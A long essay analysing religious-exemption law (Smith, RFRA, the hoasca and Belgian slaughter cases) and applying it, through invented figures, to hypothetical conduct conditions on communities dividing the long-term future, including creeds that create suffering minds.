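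In Due Course's *Singh, Sikhs, and turban exemptions* replies that few philosophers think treating people equally means treating them all the same. Barry's argument also leaves out how unevenly a law's burdens can fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a helmet law saves 100 lives a year among a million riders, of whom 5,000 are turbaned Sikhs with the same accident rate as everyone else. Repealing the law would lead to 100 more deaths a year. Enforcing it against everybody would make the 5,000 Sikhs choose between riding and a religious duty. Exempting them would lead to about one more death every two years, among people who had accepted the risk. The exemption looks better than either of the choices Barry offers, because the law benefits all riders equally but burdens the Sikhs more.

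Barry could answer that a law protecting adults from their own choices is doubtful, and that a rider who hates helmets should also be free to refuse one. His all-or-nobody argument is much stronger when each exempt act injures someone else. If a law protects children from beatings, a parent's religious reason for a beating doesn't reduce the harm to the child, and neither does the small number of such parents. So the strength of his argument depends on whether the person who benefits from an exemption also bears its risk.

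### The regard shown to familiar needs

In *Religious Freedom and the Constitution* (2007), Christopher Eisgruber and Lawrence Sager tried to find a middle position, which they call "Equal Liberty". They deny that believers have any special right to disobey general laws, but they think a government must give the needs of minority faiths the same regard as comparable mainstream needs, religious or secular.

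Eisgruber and Sager's theory, as Laycock describes it, can compare the government's treatment of a religious practice with its treatment of quite different things. If a government exempts sacramental wine from one law, it may have to exempt peyote from another. When Illinois banned yarmulkes on high-school basketball courts because they might fall off, a judge could ask how it treated eyeglasses. The comparison may even be hypothetical. The federal government won the right to build a logging road through land sacred to several Native American tribes, and Eisgruber and Sager believe it would never build such a road through land sacred to Catholics or Jews.

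Laycock asks how a judge could know whether officials would have made an exception for a better-connected group. He sees no way to tell except by asking how important the government's aim is, since officials make exceptions for well-connected groups unless the aim is too important to allow them. But judges ask that question directly under the compelling-interest test. He also doubts that many judges would be as inventive with analogies as Eisgruber and Sager, and the minority loses when a judge fails to see the analogy.

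The best reply from those who defend comparing exemptions is that a judge can then point to something the legislature has already done, whereas weighing a rite against a public aim requires the judge to say how much the rite matters. Judges are more comfortable correcting unequal treatment than announcing how much a religion deserves, as even Laycock concedes.

Both opponents and supporters of a general right to exemptions use this idea. McConnell, who favours such a right, asks whether the government would impose as heavy a burden on the majority for the same purpose. He takes the question from *People v. Philips*, an 1813 case in which a New York court refused to make a Catholic priest reveal what he had heard in confession. The judges, addressing a mostly Protestant public, asked whether anyone would tolerate a law that prevented a Protestant sacrament.

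The method works well for needs that the majority can recognize. For example, most people can imagine a Christian who must wear a head covering. The method works badly for the strangest creeds, which are also the ones most likely to be overlooked when someone divides the future. A majority that needed to turn galaxies into paperclips would have different laws throughout, and nobody can say what it would tolerate.

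### The Religious Freedom Restoration Act

Congress chose weighing over comparison when it passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act almost unanimously in 1993. The Act required judges to apply, by statute, the kind of test that *Smith* had largely removed from constitutional law.

1. A believer shows that the government has substantially burdened a sincere religious practice. It makes no difference that the rule applies to everyone, and since an amendment in 2000 the practice need not be central to the religion.
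2. The government must then show that applying the burden to this particular person furthers a compelling interest.
3. It must also show that it has no less restrictive way of furthering that interest.
4. If it fails to show either, the court excuses the believer, and the rule continues to bind everyone else.

Laycock thinks judges should treat the middle steps as a balancing test that favors the believer, in which the government's interest must "compellingly" outweigh the religious one. A minor practice then gets some protection and a vital one gets more. He prefers this sliding scale to protecting only central practices, because a judge who slightly underestimates a rite's importance then reduces its protection slightly instead of removing it entirely.

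The Act lost much of its reach in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997). A Texas city had refused to let a Catholic parish enlarge its overcrowded church because the building was in a historic district. The Supreme Court held that Congress could enforce constitutional rights against states and cities but could not redefine them, as the Act did. *Antidisestablishmentarianism*, a law-review article from the same year, called the ruling the most important church–state decision in fifty years. The Act still binds the federal government. More than half the states have since adopted their own versions, according to a lawyer for the Colorado preschools whom The Volokh Conspiracy quotes.

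State religious-freedom acts are ordinary statutes, so legislators can amend them when a claim becomes inconvenient. Laycock reports that Illinois excluded the expansion of O'Hare Airport from its act because the project required taking a cemetery. Florida excluded driver's licence photographs after Muslim women refused to remove their veils. If a council could amend a division's exemption clause as easily, the creeds that most needed the clause would be least able to rely on it.

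### The hoasca tea

The best-known case under the Act concerned another sacramental drug. União do Vegetal, a religion from Brazil with about 130 members in the United States, takes communion with hoasca, a tea containing the banned hallucinogen DMT. Federal officers seized a shipment in 1999 and threatened prosecution. In *Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled for the church without dissent.

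The government argued that the drug laws could not work with exceptions. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the Act required a reason for refusing an exception to these particular people, and that a general statement about dangerous drugs was not enough. Congress had for decades allowed hundreds of thousands of Native Americans to use peyote, which is in the same legal category as DMT, so the claim that no exception was possible was hard to believe. The trial judge had found the evidence evenly balanced on health risks and on the danger of the tea reaching recreational users. Because the government had to prove its case, it lost, though the ruling concerned only a temporary order.

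The Court thus used Blackmun's approach from *Smith*, looking at the particular exception rather than the drug laws as a whole. The church would have had a much harder time winning if its members had needed to prove that the tea was safe. A similar test for conduct conditions would have to specify who carries the burden of proof, because the evidence about a small and unfamiliar rite will often be thin on both sides.

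Canopy Forum (2020) describes court-ordered exemptions as a safety valve for laws that are sound overall but hurt a group the legislators overlooked. União do Vegetal fits that description. The essay argues that the Court abandoned this idea in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), when it used the Act to excuse a large craft-store chain from covering some contraceptives for its employees. The owners' opposition to abortion was widely shared, and legislators knew about it. The exemption also affected employees who might not share the owners' religion, so it did not fit McConnell's rule about internal injuries either.

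That criticism is fair where it concerns the burden on employees. But being well known doesn't guarantee that a group's objections will be accommodated, and the Act protects believers regardless of their number. The better objection to such an exemption is that it may burden other people.

### How often believers win

Believers may win few cases even under a generous legal test. James Ryan, in a 1992 study that a Canopy Forum essay summarizes, examined 97 reported federal appeals court decisions on exemption claims from the ten years before *Smith* and found that believers won 12. By the essay's count, they won five cases and lost fourteen in the Supreme Court from *Sherbert* in 1963 until *Smith*.

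Judging by these figures, *Smith* seems to have removed less protection than its critics feared, but the figures leave out disputes that never reached an appeals court. McConnell calls the old test a "Potemkin doctrine" in the Supreme Court, but says that legislatures and officials often adjusted their decisions to comply with it. A prison that started serving kosher meals to avoid a lawsuit would not appear in Ryan's count.

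Adam Winkler's 2006 study covered more than 450 applications of strict scrutiny in published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003. Governments won about 30 percent of them overall but 59 percent of those about religious liberty. Believers did much better than in Ryan's sample, but the two samples can't be compared directly, since Ryan included claims that failed because judges found no real burden on religion, while Winkler counted only cases that reached strict scrutiny. Laycock plausibly suggests that governments won so many of the religious cases because these are usually about conduct, which is more likely than speech to hurt someone.

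In a 2012 study of federal decisions from 1996 to 2005, Gregory Sisk and Michael Heise estimated that Muslims had about a 22 percent chance of succeeding with a free-exercise or accommodation claim, compared with 38 percent for other claimants, after controlling for factors such as the type of case. They suspected that judges saw Muslims as a security threat. These controls cannot fully measure the strength of each claim, so some of the gap may have another cause. The gap is still large enough to worry anyone who, like McConnell, relies on judges to make up for the political weakness of small religions.

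Lee Epstein and Eric Posner found a different pattern in the Supreme Court. Their 2022 study of cases argued there since 1953 found that the religious side won about 81 percent of the time under Chief Justice Roberts and about half the time before him. The winners under Roberts were mostly mainstream Christians, while in earlier decades they more often came from minority faiths. The numbers are small, the justices choose which cases to hear, and the count leaves out emergency orders such as *Tandon*. Clear exceptions include the hoasca case and *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), in which a Muslim prisoner won the right to a half-inch beard. Still, a court that usually sides with religious parties may not be especially favorable to the religions that most need its help.

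### What might replace *Smith*

The justices debated alternatives to *Smith* in their separate opinions in *Fulton*, the 2021 Philadelphia foster-care case. Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, wanted to overrule *Smith* at once and complained that the majority's narrow ruling "might as well be written on the dissolving paper sold in magic shops". The Federalist Society's *Yet what should replace Smith?* recounts that he would have returned to strict scrutiny for any law that substantially burdens religion.

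Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Brett Kavanaugh, agreed with some of this. She wrote that the historical record was "more silent than supportive" on whether the founders expected religious exemptions, but that the constitutional text and structure counted against *Smith*. She found it hard to see why free exercise, alone among First Amendment freedoms, should protect people only from discrimination. But she doubted that strict scrutiny for every burden should replace *Smith*, because the Court treats general laws that restrict speech in more varied ways.

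Barrett's concurrence then lists questions the Court would have to answer first. Should a church agency be treated the same as an individual? Should a law that makes a practice more expensive count the same as one that forbids it? Must the government's interest be compelling, or only substantial? Would believers who lost challenges to ordinary laws before 1990 now win?

Alito's rule was simpler, but Barrett better understood the difficulty. Scalia warned in *Smith* that many ordinary laws would fail the test if courts applied it honestly, and that warning still needs an answer. Barrett did not answer her own questions, and believers have remained subject to *Smith* in the meantime. The Volokh Conspiracy counts only three votes for overruling it and guesses that Barrett now thinks it at least good enough to keep.

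The Court has since made a large exception without overruling any earlier decision. In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary-school reading. It first let parents withdraw their children from the lessons, then ended the option, saying too many families were using it. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (June 2025), six justices ruled that the parents were entitled to receive notice of the lessons and to withdraw their children while the case continued.

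Alito wrote the opinion, which Barrett and Kavanaugh joined. He reasoned that the books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, that the pupils were very young, and that the lessons threatened to undermine what their parents taught them. The policy therefore faced strict scrutiny, whether or not it was generally applicable. The board said it needed to avoid disruption, but it let pupils miss other lessons, including parts of sex education. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting for three justices, objected that exposure to an idea in a storybook does not by itself burden anyone's religion and that schools could not cope with objections to every lesson.

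*Mahmoud* shows that the Court will sometimes order an exemption because of a rule's effect on believers, without finding that anyone was hostile to them. Sotomayor's practical worry about such exemptions is serious, since parents can object to almost any subject.

### Slaughter without stunning

European courts have decided a case in which a general rule had a sincere aim and a religious exemption would hurt someone other than the believer. European Union law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. It makes an exception for religious slaughter but lets member countries adopt stricter protection. In 2017 the parliament of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, voted to end the exception from January 2019. For religious slaughter it required reversible stunning, an electric shock that makes the animal unconscious but does not kill it. Wallonia, the French-speaking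 region, passed a similar law.

Jewish law requires the animal to be uninjured when the knife cuts its throat, and most Orthodox authorities reject any stunning beforehand. Muslim authorities disagree, and some accept stunning if it is reversible. The Flemish rule therefore divided the believers it affected, as Utah's statehood terms had divided the Mormons.

Jewish and Muslim organizations challenged the Flemish law, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in principle in December 2020, against the advice of its advocate general. The court accepted that the rule limited religious freedom, so the government had to justify it. It found that the rule affected only one aspect of the ritual and did not forbid religious slaughter as such. It relied on scientific opinion that prior stunning was the best way to reduce suffering, and reasoned that reversible stunning took some account of believers'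 requirement that the cut cause the death. Flanders also still let people bring in meat from animals killed without stunning elsewhere.

The judges dealt less well with hunting and fishing, which Flanders allowed without stunning. They answered that nobody can hunt an animal that is already stunned, so a stunning rule would make the idea of hunting meaningless. That is true, but an Orthodox Jew can say the same about kosher slaughter. The judges explained why hunters cannot comply with the rule, but not why Flanders should let them hunt. On Eisgruber and Sager's theory, this is the weak point in the law, because a region that tolerates animal pain for a mainstream pastime should have to explain why a minority's religious duty deserves less regard.

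In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, also ruled unanimously for Belgium. The treaty does not list animal welfare among the purposes for which a state may limit religious practice. The judges treated it as part of protecting "public morals", for the first time in a religious freedom case. They noted that moral attitudes to animals had changed, that the regional parliaments had consulted the religious communities and relied on scientific evidence, and that both laws had passed by large majorities.

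Public morals are a risky basis for the decision. A large parliamentary majority shows that most people disapprove of a practice, which is when a minority most needs protection. The animal's pain is a better reason, because it doesn't depend on how many people disapprove. It also makes the case hard for defenders of exemptions. Laycock writes that believers have "no right to inflict significant harm on nonconsenting others", and he plainly has people in mind. If animals count among those others, his principle supports Flanders, and so does Barry's argument, because a calf suffers equally whatever the butcher believes.

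A court applying the test in the US Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 would still have asked whether a less restrictive rule was possible. Austria, for example, permits religious slaughter without prior stunning if someone stuns the animal immediately after the cut. This shortens the animal's suffering but doesn't prevent it, so the answer would depend on how much pain the animal feels before it is stunned and how much of that pain a government must tolerate. Neither European court required Belgium to adopt such a rule.

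Both courts gave some weight to the availability of imported meat. But imported kosher meat also comes from animals killed without stunning, so the Belgian laws partly move the suffering abroad. Believers can keep eating meat only because other places have not passed the same law. If every share of the future carried a stunning rule, they would have nowhere to import from, and a condition that was tolerable in one region would become a complete ban on meat for them.

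Switzerland had adopted much the same rule long before. In August 1893 voters approved a popular initiative that added to the constitution a ban on bleeding any livestock without first stunning it, whatever the method of slaughter. The text mentioned no religion. About 60 percent voted for the ban, although the government and parliament had recommended rejecting it. Animal-protection societies had campaigned for it, but so had people who openly wanted to make life harder for Jews, who had gained full religious freedom only in 1874.

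An observant Jewish family in Zurich in 1894 and one in Antwerp in 2019 both had to get kosher meat from somewhere else. The Zurich family also had a grievance about motive, because many of its neighbours had voted for the slaughter ban out of hostility to Jews rather than concern for cattle. Under a test based on motive, only that grievance would count.

The Swiss ban remains in force for cattle and sheep, now as part of the animal-welfare statute. In 2002 the government dropped a plan to relax it after strong opposition, much of it from animal-protection groups. Many who defend the ban today care about animals and are not hostile to Jews. If motive decides whether a law is wrong, the ban may have become acceptable at some point since 1893, although it still forbids the same act.

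## Testing four conditions on shares of the future

The Swiss slaughter ban can look acceptable or unacceptable depending on whether it is judged by the voters' motives, the law's exceptions or its effect on Jewish families. These tests are hard to compare in real disputes because people usually disagree about the facts too, so the example below is invented and its facts are fixed. No court has ruled on anything like it, so the verdicts are inferences from the cases.

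Four communities hold shares of the future, and all of them create minds that suffer.

- A creates minds in order to punish them, because its creed commands penal rites.
- B restores wild nature, including predators, and the prey suffer.
- C creates characters for entertainment, and the characters feel what happens to them in the story.
- D creates minds for research.

Together they cause 1,000 units of suffering a year: 50 from A, 600 from B, 300 from C and 50 from D. Assume that a unit is equally bad wherever it occurs, that none of these minds chose its situation, and that their makers could relieve all the suffering if they wanted to. Who would define and count such harm is a separate problem. The drafters of the division are considering four conditions.

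- The punishment ban: no holder may create minds "in order to punish" them.
- The suffering ban: no holder may leave a mind it has created in suffering that it could relieve.
- The necessity rule: no holder may create minds that suffer "unless necessary". A council decides what is necessary, and in practice it excuses B, C and D.
- The membership bar: nobody may hold a share who belongs to a group that teaches that such punishment is right.

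### Harm covered and burden borne

Two measures help compare these conditions. The harm covered is the percentage of the 1,000 units of suffering that a condition applies to. A's burden is the suffering A must stop causing, as a percentage of what all four communities must stop causing.

| Condition | Harm covered on paper | Harm covered in practice | A's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment ban | 5% | 5% | 100% |
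| Suffering ban | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Necessity rule | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Membership bar | 0% | at most 5% | 100% |

As written, the membership bar scores zero because it forbids no act. It stops A's 50 units only if losing their shares makes the members end the rites. Suppose A has 1,000 adult members and 100 of them carry out the rites. The bar then takes shares from 900 people who have hurt nobody. It also lets someone who leaves the group but goes on punishing minds on their own keep a share.

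A causes 5 percent of the harm. Under the suffering ban, it bears 5 percent of the burden, and B, which causes most of the suffering, bears 60 percent. Under the punishment ban and the necessity rule, A bears the whole burden, 20 times its share of the harm.

### What each creed could keep

These percentages measure how much a community must stop doing, which can differ greatly from how much it loses by stopping. C could obey the suffering ban by using characters that feel nothing, and its audiences might never notice. D could do the same in many experiments, though not in research on pain itself. B could keep its wolves if it bred deer that stopped feeling anything when caught, but some of its members would no longer call the result wild. A would have to punish figures that felt nothing, which would not count as punishment under a creed that demands real suffering.

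Suppose, again with invented figures, that under the suffering ban A would lose 90 percent of what it values, B 80 percent, C 10 percent and D 40 percent. If each community counts equally, the losses add up to 220, and A's 90 is 41 percent of the total, compared with 5 percent on the other measure. The larger figure is closer to what A's believers care about, but it depends on what each community says about itself, and each has a reason to exaggerate. It is also open to Scalia's objection that no judge can tell a believer how central a practice is.

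A creed may survive the loss of a practice that seemed essential to it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Hialeah case that animal sacrifice had an important role in Judaism before the destruction of the Second Temple, and Judaism survived without it. The Mormon Church also survived giving up plural marriage, but its case shows that a community can continue while some members, here the fundamentalists, believe its creed has been lost.

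The punishment ban would end A's rite. It might not protect the victims, though, because A could pay C to stage the punishments as drama. The minds would suffer as before, but C would be creating them to entertain, so nobody would have broken the rule. The necessity rule has the same effect on A, except that A may ask the council for an excuse. Under the membership bar, even a believer who gives up the rite for ever can hold a share only by leaving the group or persuading it to change its teaching. B, C and D could carry on unchanged under all three conditions.

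### What three tests would decide

Under *Smith*, as the Hialeah case developed it, courts check only whether a rule is neutral and generally applicable. Under *Tandon*, they apply strict scrutiny if even one comparable secular activity gets better treatment. Under a balancing test, like the one in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, the rule-makers must justify any substantial burden.

| Condition | *Smith*, with the Hialeah case | *Tandon* | Balancing |
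|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment ban | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Suffering ban | Stands | Stands | Stands where the drafters can prove the harm |
| Necessity rule | Fails | Fails | Probably fails when applied to A |
| Membership bar | Fails | Fails, but a wider version might pass | Fails |

The punishment ban is flawed because it is underinclusive. Its wording is secular, since prisons punish people too, but it doesn't cover 950 of the 1,000 units, so the drafters could hardly call preventing such suffering an interest of the highest order. *Tandon* leads to the same result more directly, because the drafters allow C to cause suffering for fun.

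The drafters could defend the ban with the respectable moral view that suffering is worse when someone wants the victim to suffer. But their wording doesn't fit that view, because C's audiences may also want the characters to suffer. A ban on creating minds so that they will suffer would fit better. If all of C's productions created minds for that purpose, this ban would cover 350 units, or 35 percent of the harm, and A would bear 14 percent of the burden.

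A judge might still hesitate to strike down the punishment ban, because doing so would leave A free to torture. Under the Hialeah opinion, laws aimed at religious conduct survive strict scrutiny "only in rare cases", and a judge might decide that this is one. Part of the problem is the remedy, since striking down an unequal rule makes A and C equal by protecting neither community's victims. A reviewer of conditions on shares could instead leave the rule in force for a fixed time and require the drafters to extend it to C.

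The necessity rule fails because it depends on individualized exemptions. Hialeah's officials used the word "unnecessarily" in the same way, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that their test "devalues religious reasons for killing". Under *Fulton*, the rule would fail even if the council had never excused anyone. Under a balancing test, A could rely on Justice Blackmun's dissent in *Smith*, because the council enforces its rule against only 5 percent of the suffering. Blackmun argued that a state cannot call it essential to apply a ban without exceptions if it doesn't try to enforce the ban, since its interest is then only symbolic.

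The council might try to avoid review by excusing A the week before a hearing. In *Tandon*, California changed its household limit shortly after the worshippers applied to the Supreme Court. The Court held that withdrawing a restriction during a lawsuit does not necessarily end the case, and that believers can still get emergency relief if they face a constant threat that officials will restore it. A reviewer would need a similar rule for any council that can revoke an excuse at will.

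The distinction between belief and conduct identifies the membership bar as a penalty on belief. *Smith* forbids special disabilities based on religious views or status, and O'Connor, who wanted courts to balance competing interests, also treated the freedom to believe as absolute. *Tandon* is less reliable here. If the drafters barred members of every group that approves of creating suffering for any purpose, B, C and D would be barred too, and A could not point to a secular group that the drafters treated better, even though the bar would still punish people for what their group teaches.

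Justice Field would probably have upheld the membership bar, since he concluded that teaching or advising a crime cannot be protected. The Idaho law he approved, as quoted in his case, also covered members of groups that taught "any other crime defined by law" as a rite. If a division's terms used that wording, each new ban on conduct would automatically exclude more believers.

The tests differ over the suffering ban mainly in who must prove what. Suppose 200 of B's 600 units belong to insects, and nobody is sure insects can suffer. The drafters could include insects as a reasonable precaution under *Smith*, but B could demand evidence under a balancing test. Blackmun wrote that the Court had not let governments rely on "mere speculation about potential harms" when refusing an exception, so B might win an exception for insects.

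Balancing can also mislead if judges compare totals. Excusing A from the suffering ban would leave 950 units covered, while excusing B would leave only 400, so on totals alone A's punishments would be easier to excuse than B's forests. But each punished mind suffers just as much whether its community is large or small. O'Connor's opinion suggests it is better to ask whether an exemption would harm the individuals involved in the practice. She contrasted peyote with the Amish schooling in *Yoder*, where the record indicated that an exemption would not impair the child's health. An exemption for A would harm the minds it creates to punish.

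### A ban with an exception for research

The disagreement is sharpest if the drafters adopt the suffering ban but add a fixed exception for D's research. The ban then covers 950 units, or 95 percent of the harm, and A bears 50 units, or about 5 percent of the burden. This is very different from Hialeah's ordinances, so a court applying *Smith* as the Hialeah case developed it would probably let the ban stand.

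Under *Tandon*, A has a much better claim, because D causes exactly as much suffering as A and the drafters allow it. The drafters could point out that B and C must stop too, but the Supreme Court has said that this is "no answer". They would have to show that D's work is not comparable, or satisfy strict scrutiny.

The drafters might show it by describing their aim as reducing suffering overall. If D's 50 units a year lead to treatments that spare other minds 500, the exception serves that aim, unlike A's rites. But if the aim is to stop anyone from using a mind as a mere instrument, D's subjects have the same complaint as A's, however useful the research is. The drafters should therefore write down which aim they mean before anyone challenges the exception. With either aim, they could also require D to relieve pain wherever an experiment allows it.

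American courts are divided on how closely an exception must resemble the religious conduct. The Catholic preschools' petition in *St. Mary* describes a 7–4 split over which exceptions and what discretion keep a law from being generally applicable. If only an exception for identical secular conduct counts, A loses, because an experiment is not a penal rite. The Free Speech Center reported that at the November argument Justice Sotomayor said the Court had "a clear line now", and the Justice Department's lawyer replied that it "currently has a mess".

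Requiring identical conduct would be a poor standard for a division of the future, because drafters could protect almost any practice of their own by finding some small difference between it and a creed's. *Tandon* is too strict on drafters if one small exception can invalidate a ban that covers 95 percent of the harm. A more sensible rule would require the drafters to explain the exception when A complains, and invalidate the ban only if the explanation is bad. A balancing test comes closest to this, although judges who disagree about the value of research will disagree about the result.

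### Why an uneven burden doesn't prove hostility

Suppose that B, C and D stop causing suffering for reasons of their own the day before the suffering ban takes effect. The ban now stops only A's 50 units, so A's share of the burden rises from 5 percent to 100 percent. The ban's wording and the drafters' reasons for it haven't changed. A burden that falls entirely on one creed therefore doesn't prove that the drafters aimed at that creed, because other people's choices can produce the same result.

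The suffering ban may still be a disguised exclusion, because A may be unable to live by its creed without the rite. But the ban's effect on A doesn't show why the drafters chose it. Kennedy conceded this about such effects in the Hialeah case.

In *Smith*, Scalia supported this position with comparisons to other rights. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a hiring test for police officers, that a race-neutral rule does not need a compelling justification merely because it disadvantages one race more. Antitrust laws likewise do not need such a justification merely because they affect newspapers. O'Connor cited other cases in which a race-neutral law may be unconstitutional when it burdens one race more heavily. The two positions are compatible if an uneven burden is a reason to look for discrimination but is not enough to prove it.

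A better warning sign is a burden out of proportion to the harm a community causes. Under the punishment ban, A causes 5 percent of the harm but bears all of the burden. Under the suffering ban, A's share of the burden equals its share of the harm. After the others stop, both shares are 100 percent, so A bears the whole burden under either ban, and only the comparison with harm distinguishes the two.

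Even a large disproportion can have an innocent cause. The drafters may have written the punishment ban after a scandal in A, without having heard of C's productions. A reviewer could tell them about C and see whether they extended the ban. If they did, ignorance would be a good explanation for the gap. If they refused and gave no reason except that entertainment is normal, their refusal would be much stronger evidence than the original wording.

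A proportionate burden doesn't make a rule fair, either. Drafters who despised A might accept the loss of C's entertainment to end A's rite, and A would bear only 5 percent of the burden. But the rule would still protect 950 units' worth of other victims, which gives a reviewer less reason to strike it down.

### Five rules for drafters

Drafters should define the harm and leave the rite out of the definition. The suffering ban does this, and it also prevents A from hiring C to stage its punishments. But B and C cause 900 of the 1,000 units, and they might refuse to join a division on those terms. If only the punishment ban can win agreement, insisting on the wider rule for the sake of even-handedness would protect nobody, including A's victims. This seems to me a strong enough reason to accept the narrow ban temporarily, with a date on which the drafters must widen it or defend it again.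 Until then, A can fairly complain that C's members are allowed to do worse.

The drafters should also have to live under their own rule, because sharing the burden would give them a reason to ask whether the rule was worth it. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that Hialeah's ordinances looked like a prohibition that society would impose on Santeria worshippers "but not upon itself". If C's members write the terms, the punishment ban requires no change from them, while the suffering ban makes them redesign their entertainment.

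However, the requirement doesn't constrain drafters who never do anything like the forbidden act, such as monogamists banning plural marriage. A partial answer is to look for the most similar thing they do. Parents create minds too, and sometimes don't relieve their children's suffering when they could, so the suffering ban as written might apply to ordinary families. The drafters would surely exempt parents, perhaps because children usually have lives worth living. A might reply that the minds it punishes also benefit, since its creed holds that punishment redeems them. The drafters could reject that reply, but they would have to say what evidence of benefit they accept and apply that standard to everyone.

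Officials should have discretion to decide facts but not to rank reasons. Instead of "unless necessary", the terms could allow an experiment if it was likely to prevent more suffering than it caused and no painless method would work. A council would decide whether D met that description. It should also publish how much suffering it permits each year, because a report that it had excused 950 of 1,000 units would immediately show how little the necessity rule prohibited.

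A fixed list will sometimes give terrible results. Nobody can foresee every kind of mind that might exist in ten thousand years, and a council that may act only on listed grounds could have to forbid something harmless or permit something monstrous. Some power to make exceptions is probably unavoidable. Exceptions could expire after a short time unless the drafters added them to the list, and every community could have the right to request one on the same terms. These limits would reduce the danger but not remove it, because A would still face officials who found its reasons repellent.

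When two rules would prevent the same suffering, the drafters should choose the one that lets creeds keep more of their practice. If C may continue with characters that feel nothing, A should also be free to punish such figures. Banning even that would resemble Hialeah's ban on sacrifice in a licensed slaughterhouse.

The milder rule is harder to enforce, because an inspector can tell whether a rite took place much more easily than whether its victim felt anything. Suppose A claims to use only unfeeling figures but uses feeling ones a fifth of the time. The milder rule then leaves 10 units of suffering that a complete ban on the rite might have prevented. The drafters could require A to prove that its figures are unfeeling before using them. They would have to require the same proof from C, because the Supreme Court said in *Tandon* that a state may not trust people to be careful at work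 while presuming that they will be careless at worship. If no reliable proof exists, I think the victims' interest in not suffering should outweigh A's interest in a convincing ceremony, so both A's rite and C's productions should stop.

Finally, no condition should test membership. A rule can punish people who carry out a rite, pay for it or help prepare it, but it should not punish those who only believe the rite is holy. In the example, this protects the 900 members of A who hurt nobody.

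The case against this rule is that punishment comes too late for the victims. If A can create a million suffering minds in an afternoon, inside borders that its own police control, its teaching may be the only warning anyone gets. But the danger depends on equipment as well as belief, and a member of A who cannot create minds poses no such threat. The drafters could inspect every community that has the equipment, including B, C and D, and inspect more often where they had found violations before. Inspections would cost more than keeping a list of A's members, and communities with nothing to hide would resent them. But inspections would also find suffering in C's studios, which a list of A's members would miss.

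## Where the comparison with constitutional law fails

The four-community example assumed a reviewer with no stake in the outcome, who could send a bad rule back to its drafters and expect them to obey. American believers have something close to that, since none of the justices who heard the Hialeah case sat on the city council or stood to gain from its ordinances. But the drafters of a division would be dividing the future among themselves, so anyone they appointed to hear A's complaint would probably come from a community whose own share depended on the decision.

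### A judge from among the claimants

In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2009) uses two imaginary societies to describe the difficulty. In both, people accept that nobody may start using force against another person or their property.

In the Federation of Liberty, this principle governs only how communities treat one another. Outsiders may not enter a community to stop what it does to its own members, so some communities may keep slaves. Outsiders may shelter anyone who escapes, and a slave may appoint an agent to rescue them, but the agent may not force an inspection to find out who wants to be rescued.

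In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' liberty. That requires a single official account of liberty and a central court with final authority to interpret it. Kukathas expects the most powerful communities to capture the court and use its account against dissenters.

He sees no third possibility and reluctantly chooses the Federation, because he would rather tolerate terrible places than create a power whose decisions nobody can appeal. He adds that a Union doesn't guarantee the good it promises, since the United States began with a constitution that was devoted to liberty but accepted slavery.

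Kukathas was writing about societies in general, but drafters of conduct conditions face his choice directly. Without a court, a condition depends on each community's good will, but the strongest claimant could capture a court that has no outside judges.

The choice is less stark than Kukathas makes it, because a court can have power over only a few matters. It might decide whether a community is torturing or imprisoning anyone, for example, and have no say about worship or marriage. Kukathas could reply that the court would decide for itself where its powers ended. That is a fair worry, but it applies to every constitutional court, and some have stayed within limits for long periods.

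Ordinary judges are also not entirely outside the disputes they decide. Politicians appoint Supreme Court justices, and the justices who decided the polygamy cases shared the public's contempt for Mormons. But they did not get any of the church's land. If a community lost its share for breaking a condition and the others divided it, every judge from those other communities would have a reason to convict. Drafters could remove that reason by barring anyone who hears a case from receiving forfeited resources. They could also draw judges by lot from communities that neither follow the disputed practice nor compete with those that do. This might provide plenty of judges if there were thousands of communities, but none would qualify if there were only four.

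### What a signature proves

A division may not need a neutral judge if everyone accepts its terms in advance, but an iron-clad contract would enforce whatever terms the stronger side obtained. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make such contracts possible, so the parties would not have to trust one another. They also point out that the result of any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree.

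Suppose, with invented figures, that a conduct condition would destroy 90 percent of what a share is worth to a certain creed. The others offer it 25 galaxies on that condition, which it values as much as 2.5 galaxies without restrictions. If it could hold 10 galaxies with no agreement, it will refuse. If it could hold only 2, it will sign. In general, a creed gains by signing when

s(1 − l) > d

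where s is the share on offer, l is the fraction of its value that the condition destroys, and d is what the creed could hold without a deal. Its rivals can bring this about by offering more or by softening the condition. They can also do it by making d smaller, as Congress did to the Mormons before Utah's statehood, and a powerful coalition may find that the cheapest method.

A signature therefore shows only that the offer was better than the alternative. It would be good evidence of fairness if the alternative had been fair. If fairness entitles this creed to 25 galaxies unconditionally, the others would have to offer at least 250 to make the condition worth accepting. The gap between 25 and 250 shows how much a weak creed gives up when it signs.

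But the drafters can't just declare an unrestricted share to be everyone's fair starting point. A's creed, with its penal rites, was never entitled to torture minds, so nobody owes it 225 extra galaxies for stopping. The drafters therefore have to know whether a creed had a right to its practice before they can tell what its consent is worth, and bargaining was supposed to let them avoid that question.

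Consent is still useful for conditions that don't concern victims. The others could offer a creed several packages that are equally acceptable to themselves, perhaps fewer galaxies with looser terms or more galaxies with stricter ones. The creed's choice would be better evidence of what it valued than any testimony before a judge. But such a bargain has limited authority, because the same people could agree to quite different terms a century later. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, some people would settle for little now because a modest amount satisfies their strongest wants, yet once they were very rich, each further galaxy might matter to them as much as the last.

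### Creeds with nothing left but belief

When the Mormon Church gave up plural marriage, its members could still pray, baptize converts and raise their children in the faith, and they valued these things for their own sake. If a condition limits wire goods to a thousandth of every share, members of the paperclip sect may still believe in paperclips, write books about them and meet every week to discuss them. But their creed values all this only as a way to get more paperclips, so freedom of belief makes up for little of what they lose under the limit.

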